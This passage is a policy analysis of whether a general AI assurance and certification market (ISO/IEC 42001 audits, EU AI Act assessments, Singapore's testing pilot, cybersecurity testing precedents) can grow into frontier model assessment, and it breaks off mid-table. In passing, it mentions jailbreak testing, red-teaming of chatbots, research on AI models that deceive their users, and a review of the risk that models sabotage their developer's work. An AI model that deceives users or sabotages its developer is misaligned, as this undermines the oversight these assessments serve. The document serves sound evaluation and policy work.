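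Several of the rules protect impartiality. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". The people who audit a client may not decide whether to grant the certificate. These rules prevent certifiers from assessing their own work, but the client still chooses the certifier and pays its fee.

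Auditors need a university-level education or its equivalent, 24 hours of relevant training, recent experience of auditing management systems, and four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one of them related to AI. The audit team as a whole must know the relevant AI technology. Its leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until 2027 three information security audits are enough, which makes it easy for information security auditors to lead the first AI audits.

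The audit has two stages. The auditors first study how the client's management system is designed, including its AI policy and risk assessment. They then check whether the client follows its own policies and procedures and whether the system works. They interview staff, watch processes and sample records. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller audit, and the client needs a new certificate after three years.

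At the recruitment software company, the auditors would ask whether managers had identified unfair ranking as a risk and made someone responsible for it. They would look for records of bias tests and of what the company did about the results. They would not normally submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications themselves.

ISO/IEC 42006 is stricter about access than the guidelines the British government plans. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without that material, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until they agree on access. The weakness is that the certifier decides what is adequate, and it could lose its fee by refusing to go ahead.

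### What the certificate leaves unproved

A certificate is good evidence that a company had a working system for managing AI, within a stated scope, when the auditors took their sample. It does not prove anything about a particular product, and it must include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. According to NABCB's checklist, a management system audit is also not an audit of legal compliance.

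Anthropic, a frontier developer, also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB (the American counterpart of UKAS), issued it. The certificate shows customers that Anthropic has assigned responsibilities for AI and has processes for managing risk. This is relevant to frontier assessment, which also examines how developers run themselves. But the certificate does not show whether a given Claude model could help someone carry out a biological attack, or whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

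Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers some of what is missing. A laboratory is accredited for particular kinds of test, and must show that its methods are valid and that it understands the uncertainty in its results. An accredited laboratory that ran the paired-application test would have to know the margin of error around the six-point gap.

This kind of accreditation is routine in other fields. APAC (2026), the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, reports 72,903 accredited laboratories and 616 accredited proficiency testing providers, which typically send the same sample to many laboratories and compare the results. An AI equivalent could send several assessors the same model with a known fault and check which ones find it.

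APAC lists laboratory testing separately from the certification of AI management systems, and certification is further along for AI. Adam Leon Smith chairs the AI Quality Infrastructure Consortium, an international group that UKAS brought together. He writes that the group promotes ISO/IEC 42001, and he describes harmonised approaches to AI testing as an ambition. The difficulty with testing is finding a method that gives similar results in different laboratories. Chemists who follow the same procedure on the same water sample should get similar results, but two teams that try to get the same model to show a dangerous ability may get very different ones because one team is better at it. Until there is a written method that removes most of that difference, UKAS has little to accredit a laboratory against for testing frontier models.

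### How many certifiers have accreditation

In September 2025 UKAS named seven certifiers that were close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and said that 12 more were applying. BSI, LRQA and ISOQAR had gained it by March 2026, with ISOQAR's accreditation reported in Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026).

Accreditors abroad have also been approving certifiers. ANAB accredited DEKRA in November 2025, according to DEKRA's *New Certification Provides Independent Proof of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), and DQS in February 2026 (DQS, 2026). It has also accredited Perry Johnson Registrars and, from 13 August 2026, ControlCase. In September, Lagonsin's *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (2026) reported that the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had approved four certifiers.

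At least nine certifiers, including Schellman, had accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 by September 2026. This figure counts each certifier once, unlike the sum of the accreditors' totals, because some firms have more than one accreditor. BSI (2026), for example, holds accreditation from the British, Dutch and American bodies. The real figure is probably higher, because this count leaves out the other three certifiers in the Australian and New Zealand total and any that UKAS accredited without much publicity.

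Growth is slow partly because accreditation checks take time. ControlCase applied on 31 March 2025, according to ANAB, and was accredited more than 16 months later. In September 2026, ANAB listed three other firms as applicants for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation.

UKAS has also begun to accredit the certification of individuals, the route Britain chose for its assurance profession. PECB, a company that certifies professionals, announced that UKAS had extended the company's accreditation to cover certificates for lead auditors of AI management systems. This starts to fill the gap that the government found in 2025, though only for audits of management systems.

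The supply of accredited certifiers is weak evidence of demand for their certificates. A Good Certification Group is the newest of the four certifiers in Lagonsin's article. One of its first clients was Revio, a consultancy that advises other companies on AI risk and wanted to go through the process itself. The certifier's chief executive complained that businesses have seen certification as necessary to stay competitive. That suggests commercial pressure drives the market, and this pressure can disappear if customers stop asking for certificates.

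### Which systems need a third party under the EU AI Act

A legal duty is harder to avoid. The EU's AI Act requires developers to put high-risk AI systems through a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before placing them on the market. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Developers can do most of these assessments themselves, which limits the new market for outside assessors.

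In the EU system, the outside assessors are organisations called notified bodies. Member states designate them to check products against EU law, and Article 43 of the AI Act sets out when a developer must use one.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Original deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, education and most other standalone high-risk uses | The developer | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
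| Biometric systems | The developer, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The recruitment program is therefore high-risk under EU law, but its developer can still declare it compliant without paying anyone outside the company. New York City goes further and requires an independent bias audit of hiring tools, which a later section covers.

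Where the Act does require a notified body, the assessment can go deeper than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. For biometric systems, the notified body examines the technical documentation and can see the training and test data. It can run its own tests if the developer's tests are inadequate and, as a last resort, get access to the trained model and its parameters. But when the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place, so private assessors don't get that work.

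A notified body must also be established in an EU member state, or in a country whose assessors the EU has agreed to recognise. Without such an agreement between the UK and the EU, a British firm would need a subsidiary in the EU.

### What the EU delay did to demand

The EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI because the technical standards were late. Without the standards, companies couldn't be sure how to show that they complied, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and legislators adopted the final text on 29 June 2026, five weeks before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. The new dates, listed in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, are 16 months later for standalone systems and 12 months later for AI in products, according to Secure Privacy's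 *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

An assurance start-up that hired staff for August 2026 has to pay them for up to 16 extra months before the expected demand arrives. Clients have less reason to hurry, though some will still prepare early. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways warned that start-ups have to invest before they know the rules, and the EU case shows that the rules can change even after they become law.

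The delay may reduce demand for outside assessment as well as postpone it. If the biometric rules had applied in August 2026 without official standards, developers would have needed notified bodies to assess their systems. Better standards make an assessor's job easier, but if the official standards are ready by December 2027, developers that follow them in full can assess themselves instead of hiring a notified body.

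Most of the compulsory third-party work is likely to go to established product-safety firms. A company that already checks medical devices has the clients and the legal status, and it can add AI specialists. The final text strengthens this advantage by calling for unified standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The Commission's original proposal also favoured these firms. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that it would have AI systems subject to both sets of rules follow the product procedure. Product-safety bodies wanting to assess high-risk AI would have until 2 February 2028 to apply for designation under the Act.

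### Singapore's experiment in matchmaking

Singapore tried to create customers for AI testing firms without a purchase condition or a legal duty. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation and IMDA paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to IMDA. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries.

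The testing exercise described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* had ground rules that kept it close to what a customer would want to know. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, which ruled out proofs of concept, and had to use at least one large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or used the application, and had to test the whole application. The testing had to be technical instead of a check of compliance with a process, so an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would not have qualified.

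The AI Verify Foundation published 17 case studies, one for each deployer, on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. Its *AI Assurance Roundtable* puts the total effort at "hundreds of hours". Taken literally, that is fewer than 60 hours per application, enough for a focused test but not for a long investigation.

The main lesson was that testing an application differs from testing the model inside it. A hospital can tolerate far fewer invented answers than a company helpdesk, even if both use the same model. An application also connects the model to databases, business processes and older software, and any of these can fail. Damazo-Santos (2025), in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*, quotes a foundation director as saying that the stakes are "much higher" in such uses than in chatbots and personal productivity tools.

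The foundation believed that most work on AI testing had concentrated on the safety of models, and it wanted testers to pay more attention to the reliability of applications. This is a sensible aim for companies trying to adopt AI. But the pilot, one of the most practical government attempts to build an assurance market, deliberately directed assessors away from model safety, the usual subject of frontier assessment.

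Matchmaking addresses the coordination problem described earlier. Deployers who didn't know where to find a tester met one, and testers got real applications to work on. But the fact that 17 deployers joined a government pilot is weak evidence that they would pay full price for a test every year. Repeat purchases would be better evidence, but the case studies were not designed to measure them.

The pilot led IMDA to consult on a starter kit for testing applications, which the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes as voluntary guidelines. At that stage, the kit covered four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to deliberate attack. Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly* reports that the foundation and IMDA opened a successor to the pilot in July 2025, a sandbox that connects deployers with testers. If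 buyers come to expect tests for the same few risks, assessors can reuse their methods and charge less.

### What assessors learn from these customers

Assessors become good at the work that customers pay for. Those who certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 learn to follow a responsibility through an organisation, compare what staff do with the written policy, and notice when records are missing. They also learn to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed, as ISO/IEC 42006 requires. This skill is clearly useful in frontier assessment, and an auditor who has used it at a bank could learn to apply it at a frontier developer, although the developer's technology and security would be much less familiar.

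Notified bodies learn to judge technical evidence against legal requirements and to refuse approval when it is inadequate. They see far more of a product than management auditors usually do. Most of their experience will come from medical devices and other physical products, where the intended use is clear. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so an assessor can't work through its risks in the same way.

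Procurement could develop almost any skill among assessors, because the buyer sets the requirements. A department that accepts management certificates will pay for more management audits, while one that requires tests on its own data will pay people to design those tests. Governments that want assessors with deeper technical skills could therefore use tenders to develop those skills, including for systems in defence and critical infrastructure.

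Singapore's testers learned to identify which failures matter in a particular business and to build tests for them. Their work is closest to frontier testing when they test for deliberate attacks. People who try to make a bank's chatbot disclose customer data use some of the same tricks as people who try to get dangerous instructions out of a frontier model. But the bank's testers can recognise a leaked account number without help, while frontier testers may need a biologist to judge whether the model's answer was dangerous.

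## The view that a general assurance market will grow into frontier capacity

The British government treats everyday assurance and frontier assessment as parts of one industry. It intended its £11 million fund to help companies adopt AI and also to create a market that is, in the roadmap's words, "equipped to deal with the risks posed by advancing AI capabilities". According to the OECD, the fund concentrates on the eight sectors in Britain's industrial strategy and runs alongside AISI's work on advanced AI. The policy assumes that firms that start by checking hiring tools and chatbots can later assess the most dangerous models.

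Industry bodies and researchers support parts of this view. In *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) expect third-party assurance to have spillover effects, including "expanding the UK's AI assurance skills and supplier base". Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways treat auditing, AI security and alignment as a single market and argue that a large British share would support national security. techUK calls AI auditing "the most mature and consequential corner of the market" and expects professional certification to start there. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that an industry may become more capable over time once it organises itself as a profession.

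On this view, general assurance work trains people who can later assess frontier AI. Suppose the firm that audits the recruitment program has 20 employees. They learn to design tests, use the same software as government evaluators, and get used to telling clients things they would rather not hear, while fees from supermarkets and banks pay their salaries. When a frontier developer or a government needs another assessor, the firm has to hire some specialists but doesn't have to start from nothing. A hundred such firms would give a country many more candidates than a handful of specialist non-profits. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add that if a government institute does all the work, a budget cut could stop it, and that a market with many evaluators and many sources of money offers some protection against that.

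Some of the best-known advocates of a larger market describe growth in the opposite direction, from frontier work to everyday work. Soder and Oueslati want the EU to require outside assessment of general-purpose models unless the developer can't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. They expect this certainty to attract new evaluators, lower costs and help a broader assurance market grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe an ecosystem that developed around AISI, including the frontier assessors Apollo Research and Faculty. They credit it with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, but those are DSIT's totals for the whole British assurance market, including 225 AI developers, so they can't measure the ecosystem around AISI. If frontier work does help the everyday market grow, a government that wants frontier capacity should pay for frontier work and let the everyday market develop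 from it.

### Trained staff

Staff are the most plausible route from general assurance to frontier work, because people can change jobs more easily than firms can change their business. In research for the government, the Alan Turing Institute found that every AI auditor needs to understand risks and ways to reduce them, regulatory and ethical compliance, and the client's sector. Auditors must also be able to judge a system's wider effects on society. The institute found these skills spread across existing occupational standards, none of which describes the combination. Much of the material needed to train auditors may therefore already exist.

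Ordinary auditors also know how to run an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes this skill from subject expertise and recommends borrowing it from financial auditing, which has standards for what counts as evidence, how to identify the risk of a material misstatement, and quality control within audit firms. An auditor who has learned to ask a bank for its original test logs instead of a summary will ask a frontier developer for the same.

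Training and experience improve audits. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which reviews auditing in other fields, cites a study in which better-trained teams found significantly more violations in supply chains, and a randomised trial in which training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But these inspectors got better at the kind of inspection they already did, so the studies aren't evidence that skill in one kind of audit carries over to a much harder kind, as the spillover argument requires.

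Most compliance work, however, trains people to audit governance, which the Turing Institute says takes less technical knowledge than testing systems. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that an audit team lacking some of the necessary expertise state how this affects its conclusions. If a team of compliance auditors examined whether a model could help with a biological attack, it would have to state that its lack of expertise affected most of its findings.

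Everyday assurance work is better preparation for testing some frontier dangers than others. Thurnherr and colleagues note that expertise in cyber security exists both inside and outside government, and that much of the information for designing tests of cyber misuse is not secret. A growing business of testing companies' chatbots and AI agents by attacking them could therefore train future frontier testers in cyber security. Biology is harder, because few people can design good biosecurity tests, some of the tests require classified data, and demand for bias audits won't train people in virology.

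Compliance auditors might have a better chance at reviewing evidence than at testing models, because reviewing resembles ordinary auditing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts about a model, for example by trying to make it deceive its users, and analysing existing evidence, for example by checking whether the conclusions of a developer's risk report follow. He suspects that these tasks need very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both.

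So far, however, technical researchers have done much of this reviewing too. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. Brundage and colleagues also look beyond the compliance industry for staff. They recommend on-the-job training in teams from several organisations, and extra training for academics, who already have many of the technical skills and could earn additional income by auditing frontier companies.

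In the short term, a larger everyday market could leave frontier assessors with fewer staff. If a grant lets a bias-audit firm hire two engineers who can also test frontier models, AISI or a specialist assessor may lose them. The pool of qualified staff grows only when firms train people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. British assurance firms already do some of this training.

### Inspect and other shared tools

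AISI has made the most practical contribution to a common industry so far. In May 2024 it released Inspect, software for testing AI models that anyone can use and modify for free. A researcher can use Inspect to set up a test with several steps, run it on different models, score the results consistently and keep a detailed log. A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Over 50 people and organisations contributed to Inspect in its first months, according to an AISI announcement, and the number has since passed 240.

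An everyday assessor could use Inspect to test the recruitment program if a language model does the ranking. The assessor would load the pairs of invented applications, write a rule that records which application in each pair ranks higher, and rerun the test whenever the software company updated the program. An employee who had done this for a year would find the logs of a frontier test familiar.

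Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why a frontier assessor gave up its own software. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own system, and it expected switching to take weeks of effort, introduce bugs and reduce its control over the design. But converting tests into its partners' formats had been painful, and Apollo expected Inspect to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, such as secure enclosures for testing AI agents. After a three-month trial, it decided to build all its new tests on Inspect. METR has built a cloud platform on Inspect and contributes to the code.

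These cases show that a shared tool saves time for organisations that already do frontier work. AISI names Apollo, METR and other government institutions as users of Inspect, but no compliance firms. Compliance firms may also use Inspect, but there is no public example of one using it to move into frontier assessment.

Besides the software, a frontier assessor needs safe places to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit the use of developers' models, and enough computing power to host large models. Most teams were building these from scratch, so AISI released a free Engineering Playbook in 2026. Even with the playbook, a new firm would have to invent tests for dangerous abilities and find experts to judge the answers. Ready-made tests are less valuable for this purpose because developers can run them too.

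Somebody also has to maintain the tools. The team behind Inspect Evals, which AISI, CAISI and METR use, has a page on the charitable funding site Manifund (Manifund's *Inspect Evals*). Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that Inspect would need sustained government support to become the industry standard. Paying for that support would help new assessors cheaply, and frontier specialists would benefit even if no compliance firm ever joined them.

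### Income between frontier contracts

A frontier developer may want an outside assessor for a few weeks before a release and then not again for months. Fees from everyday clients could pay the assessor's staff in the meantime, which would make the firm less likely to close and less dependent on any one developer.

Staff who spend most of the year checking those clients' management records, however, get no practice at attacking models. If certificates bring in a steady profit, the firm's managers would have little reason to keep a virologist on the payroll for an occasional contract. Income from routine work supports frontier capacity if the same people can do both kinds of work, or if the owners accept a lower profit. AI security tests meet the first condition better than management audits do.

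Income from everyday assurance is also uncertain. *Where are we now with AI assurance?*, an article from ICAEW, the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes an interviewee who thinks more assurers are probably still working out how to assure AI tools than are doing it. The interviewee adds that companies can still get insurance without AI assurance. In another ICAEW article, *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, accountants and AI specialists discuss where auditors could find the basics of the necessary skills. Accountants have plenty of clients and a long tradition of independent reporting, so their uncertainty suggests the everyday market is some way from supporting frontier capacity as well.

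### Professional habits and rising standards

Auditors need rules to rely on when a client objects to a finding. *Outsider Oversight* cites research on Belgium, where a shift towards more rule-based standards for financial audits reduced errors and made auditors more independent. If AI auditors acquired similar habits with ordinary clients, they could keep those habits when auditing frontier developers.

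Outside management certification, AI auditing has few such rules. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents don't specify the auditor's role, and fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard or certification. About two thirds of the audits in the review are only concepts or proposals, so commercial auditors may be more consistent than researchers. But the results show little sign of a settled practice that auditors could apply to harder work.

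Supporters of accreditation reply that standards can start low and rise. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with requirements that become more demanding over time. This would give firms a reason to invest in skills before they need them.

However, a stricter standard improves only what it measures. A more demanding version of ISO/IEC 42001 might require better records and clearer responsibilities, but an auditor could still meet it without attacking a model. Firms that qualified under the old rules would also have reason to oppose expensive new ones. Written procedures also take time to agree on. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* points out that attacks, tools and methods keep changing in the meantime, and that auditors need regular retraining. A scheme could reduce this problem by making auditors retake practical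 tests that the examiners update often.

### What happened in security testing

The government's preferred comparison is cyber security, where it has helped to build several markets for testing and certification. They differ greatly in difficulty.

| Scheme | Start | What the assessor does | Size or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | 1990s | Evaluates a security product against detailed requirements | Often six months to a year per product |
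| CHECK | By the early 2000s | Tries to break into government and critical infrastructure systems | Open only to companies the government has approved |
| CREST | 2006 | Accredits security companies and examines individual testers | Over 370 member companies worldwide |
| Cyber Essentials | June 2014 | Reviews a questionnaire on basic protections; the Plus level adds a technical audit | 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 15,185 went on to Plus |
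| CBEST | 2014 | Imitates real attackers against important financial institutions | Reserved for highly qualified teams |

The hardest work in the table is penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system with the methods a criminal or a foreign state might use. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes CHECK as the scheme for such tests on public sector and critical infrastructure systems. The NCSC's predecessor, CESG, created the scheme.

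*Analysis and recommendations for standardization in penetration testing and vulnerability assessment*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, describes how this market worked in the mid-2010s, based on interviews with 54 testers, clients and officials. CESG had originally examined testers itself on a "practical assault course". When it couldn't keep up with demand, it began to accept qualifications from industry bodies such as CREST, provided testers also had a security clearance and met other conditions. To join CHECK, a company had to submit its testing method and examples of earlier reports, and employ at least one qualified team leader and one team member.

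This history partly supports the optimists, because a government body set a high standard and private organisations expanded the supply of people who could meet it. CREST began as a small British non-profit. When it was a little over ten years old, Computer Weekly reported that it had just under 200 member companies, and CREST later reported more than 370 in dozens of countries. Its members also sell services such as incident response, so these figures don't show how many firms could carry out the hardest tests.

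Individual testers did progress from routine work to difficult work. CREST estimated that its lowest qualification required 2,500 hours of experience, the next 6,000 and the third 10,000, or about one and a half, three and a half and six years at 1,700 hours a year. A higher qualification covered teams that imitate real attackers against critical infrastructure, mainly in CBEST. At every level, though, the work consisted of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The equivalent in AI would be someone who starts by attacking a shop's chatbot and ends by attacking a frontier model, and ISO/IEC 42001 audits would not be part of that progression.

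Cyber Essentials, the closest equivalent to everyday compliance work, came too late to have produced the specialists. When it launched in June 2014, CHECK had existed for more than a decade and CREST for about eight years. In this case, expertise moved from difficult work to simple work. CREST built an assessment framework for the new scheme. The technical security industry had founded CREST with government support, according to Business Chief's *Who can you trust?*. Security Buyer's *RandomStorm Achieves CREST Accreditation* describes one company accredited around that time as an existing CHECK consultancy that already sold penetration tests.

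Individual firms have similar histories. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, advertises its CHECK service as "born from a defence heritage" (*NCSC Green Light CHECK IT Security Health Check ITHC, CREST Defence*). ProCheckUp, which dates from 1999, lists penetration testing and simulated attacks first among its specialisms, and also sells audits for information security certificates and payment card rules. Both descriptions are sales material. NCC Group, one of the largest British testing companies, is a partial exception. It started in 1999 with a software escrow business, which held copies of suppliers' source code in case they went bankrupt. It became a leading security tester largely by buying specialist firms, including the Dutch company Fox-IT in 2015.

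Cyber Essentials has nonetheless grown into a large market. Certifiers issued 37,298 basic certificates and 11,950 Plus certificates in the year to March 2025, according to NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure*. The later figures in the table come from CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), which uses government data. It estimates that 52% of large employers obtained a certificate that year, but only 1.4% of businesses with fewer than ten employees did. The Plus audits, which include scans for known weaknesses, give junior testers some paid practice, but there is no evidence that this has increased the number of teams qualified for CBEST.

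A larger market also didn't guarantee good testing. Knowles and colleagues' interviewees complained of inconsistent services and reports, and Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards* describes testers' frustration with competitors who sold vulnerability assessments "badged as penetration tests". Such an assessment can be little more than an automatic scan, while a client buying a penetration test is paying for skilled people to attack its systems. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, the longer academic study by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, found no empirical review of how effective penetration testing was in practice. The precedent therefore shows that a government can help create a testing industry, but it provides much less evidence about how well the industry tests.

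Certifying individual testers had its own problems. NCC Group (2021) accepted CREST's findings that a small number of its staff had broken CREST's code of conduct and a non-disclosure agreement in about 2012 to 2014. CREST found no evidence that the company knew about this or that any candidate gained an unfair advantage in an exam. The case shows that a professional body can enforce its code, though CREST's investigation ended about seven years after the breaches.

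Knowles and colleagues also found that interviewees strongly opposed a new formal standard for individual testers, because techniques changed too quickly for a written document, and preferred the existing exams. Qualification requirements can change without a new international standard. In November 2024, for example, the NCSC stopped accepting approved exams as the qualification for CHECK testers and required professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council instead (NCSC, *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard*, 2024).

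Common Criteria evaluation is thorough but slow. Interviewees praised its rigour but thought it would be hard to apply to the services and deadlines their clients wanted. It requires a lot of information about the system's surroundings and is poorly suited to live systems that keep changing. Britain has since stopped issuing its own Common Criteria certificates and only recognises those of other countries. An AI model can change even faster than a security product, and a developer might release a successor before a year-long evaluation finished.

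CBEST is the best precedent for frontier assessment, because it tests defences against rare but very damaging attacks. The Bank of England and other financial authorities created it because they wanted important institutions to undergo tests that most customers would never buy. According to CREST, a related scheme called STAR-FS is just as rigorous but gives regulators a smaller part in running the tests. Specialists already existed, regulators gave them a demanding job, and the market then took over more of the work. For AI, this would mean governments have to commission difficult tests themselves if they want firms to become good at running them.

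The comparison with penetration testing is imperfect because frontier testers learn less from practice, which makes the spillover argument even harder to support. A penetration tester who reaches the bank's payment system has a clear result to learn from, but a frontier tester who fails to find a dangerous ability can't be sure the model lacks it.

### Where today's frontier assessors came from

The history of frontier assessment is short, but the best-known assessors had clear starting points.

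| Assessor | How it began |
|---|---|
| METR | In 2022, as a team at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit; independent since 2023 |
| Apollo Research | In 2023, as a group researching deception by AI systems |
| Irregular | In 2023, under the name Pattern Labs, as a security company for frontier AI |
| SecureBio | As a non-profit working to prevent biological catastrophes |
| Gryphon Scientific | As a consultancy on biosecurity and public health |
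| Faculty | In 2014, as a company that trained scientists for jobs in data science, and then as an AI consultancy |
| Advai | In 2020, as a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses |

METR and Apollo came from AI safety research, Irregular from offensive security, and SecureBio and Gryphon from biology. None began in compliance. They already had the rare skills and applied them to frontier models when those models became capable enough to require such testing.

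Faculty and Advai are the closest to what the British government has in mind, because both had ordinary commercial customers. Faculty spent years building AI systems for companies and public bodies before it took on frontier work, including designing biology tests that Anthropic used on its Claude models. This is good evidence that income from other business can fund a firm's move into frontier assessment. But Faculty earned that income by building AI, so its staff were already machine learning specialists. Advai tested AI for businesses and defence customers, which is the most technical kind of everyday assurance.

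Government demand also helped. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, brought in Faculty, Advai and Gryphon to work on the risks of frontier models. As with CBEST, a public body gave existing specialists harder problems.

There are few examples of compliance firms moving towards frontier work. Schellman's certification of Anthropic covers only the company's management system. Holistic AI, a London company known for bias audits and governance software, took a step towards frontier work in 2025 when it published tests of how well several leading models resisted well-known jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. But anyone with ordinary access to a model can try these jailbreaks, and the results show little about what a skilled attacker could get from it.

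Britain's security services had demanding requirements early on, and they didn't find what they needed in the general market either. Karner and colleagues report, from 15 interviews in the defence and security sector, that these organisations built their own capacity because they had the skills and the outside market was at a very early stage. They still do most assurance themselves and use outside tools for some specialised tasks. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released one of its own tools, Bailo, which tracks AI models and their documentation. The armed forces have less expertise, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical" to them. Police forces have bought routine tests, such as checks on the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition. The organisations with the most difficult problems therefore buy the least from outside firms, partly because so much of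 their work is secret.

This is evidence against the idea that compliance work leads naturally to frontier work, but it isn't conclusive. DSIT counted only 84 specialist assurance firms in Britain in 2024, many of them young, and there have been few frontier contracts to compete for. NCC Group took more than a decade to grow from a software escrow business into a leading security testing firm. A compliance firm could make a similar move into frontier work in the 2030s, but that would be too late if catastrophic risks arise sooner.

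The histories suggest that governments wanting frontier capacity should support the parts of the everyday market where firms practise skills that frontier developers need. A firm does this when it tries to hijack a bank's AI agent, but mostly not when it reviews the bank's AI policy. Britain's programme makes little distinction between these two kinds of work, and its consortium expects to start professional certification with AI auditing, which covers both.

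Large compliance firms can also buy the skills they lack. In 2024 Deloitte, one of the four biggest accounting firms, bought Gryphon Scientific, which had tested Anthropic's models for biological risks the year before. Deloitte's income from thousands of ordinary clients could support Gryphon's scientists through long gaps between frontier contracts, which fits the steady-income argument. But Deloitte could buy these skills only because Gryphon's biologists had already spent years working on biosecurity for customers unconnected to AI assurance.

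## The view that frontier auditing needs its own institutions

If compliance firms don't grow into frontier assessors on their own, governments and developers could build institutions for frontier assessment directly. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy chief, and colleagues published the most detailed plan for this in January 2026. The paper appeared with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded. AVERI plans some pilot audits but mainly promotes the idea, and Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it is not trying to be the auditor.

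Some of the paper's 48 authors have a stake in the plan. Seven work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or UL Solutions, which test or certify AI systems or other products. The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

### What a frontier audit covers

In a frontier audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information. If a developer says that, before release, it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, verification establishes whether the tests took place and gave the reported results, and evaluation establishes whether they were good enough. Brundage and colleagues want both because a developer that claims very little can easily pass verification.

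The plan covers companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and it concentrates on those that keep their models' weights private. A company that only builds products on someone else's model is outside it. The authors propose eight principles:

- Scope of risks: audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that grow out of people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence.
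- Whole company: auditors should examine how the developer runs itself and uses its computing hardware, as well as its models.
- Levels of assurance: each report should state how much confidence its conclusions deserve.
- Access: auditors should see enough to check the claims, in secure settings that protect trade secrets and also keep the developer from watching or influencing the tests.
- Continuous monitoring: a conclusion should lapse when the system changes enough to undermine it.
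- Independent experts: a lead auditor with no direct stake in the developer should take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists where needed.
- Rigour: audits should follow a standard process, but the auditors should choose their own methods and criteria.
- Clarity: the board should get the full report, and the public a fair summary.

The scope is wider than catastrophic risk. In the paper's comparison with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and failures, the scope covered every case that involved a frontier system and did serious damage. Many of the harms it includes, such as bad medical information or a deleted file, are familiar to everyday assessors.

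The second principle, the most distinctive, is meant to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor might approve a developer's main chatbot while a riskier model runs inside the company, or the developer might give the approved chatbot a new tool a week later. A model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation might still do harm as part of an agent that carries out long tasks. The public service might be secure while the stored weights are easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without its safeguards.

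Everyday assurance usually avoids this problem by addressing a narrower question. An audit of the recruitment program only has to establish how that program treats applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 audits cover the whole organisation, but the auditors don't attack the models. A frontier audit would have to do both and combine the results, and the paper acknowledges that there is no standard way to do that yet.

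### The four assurance levels

The authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs are loose estimates, which they call highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Time | Cost | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
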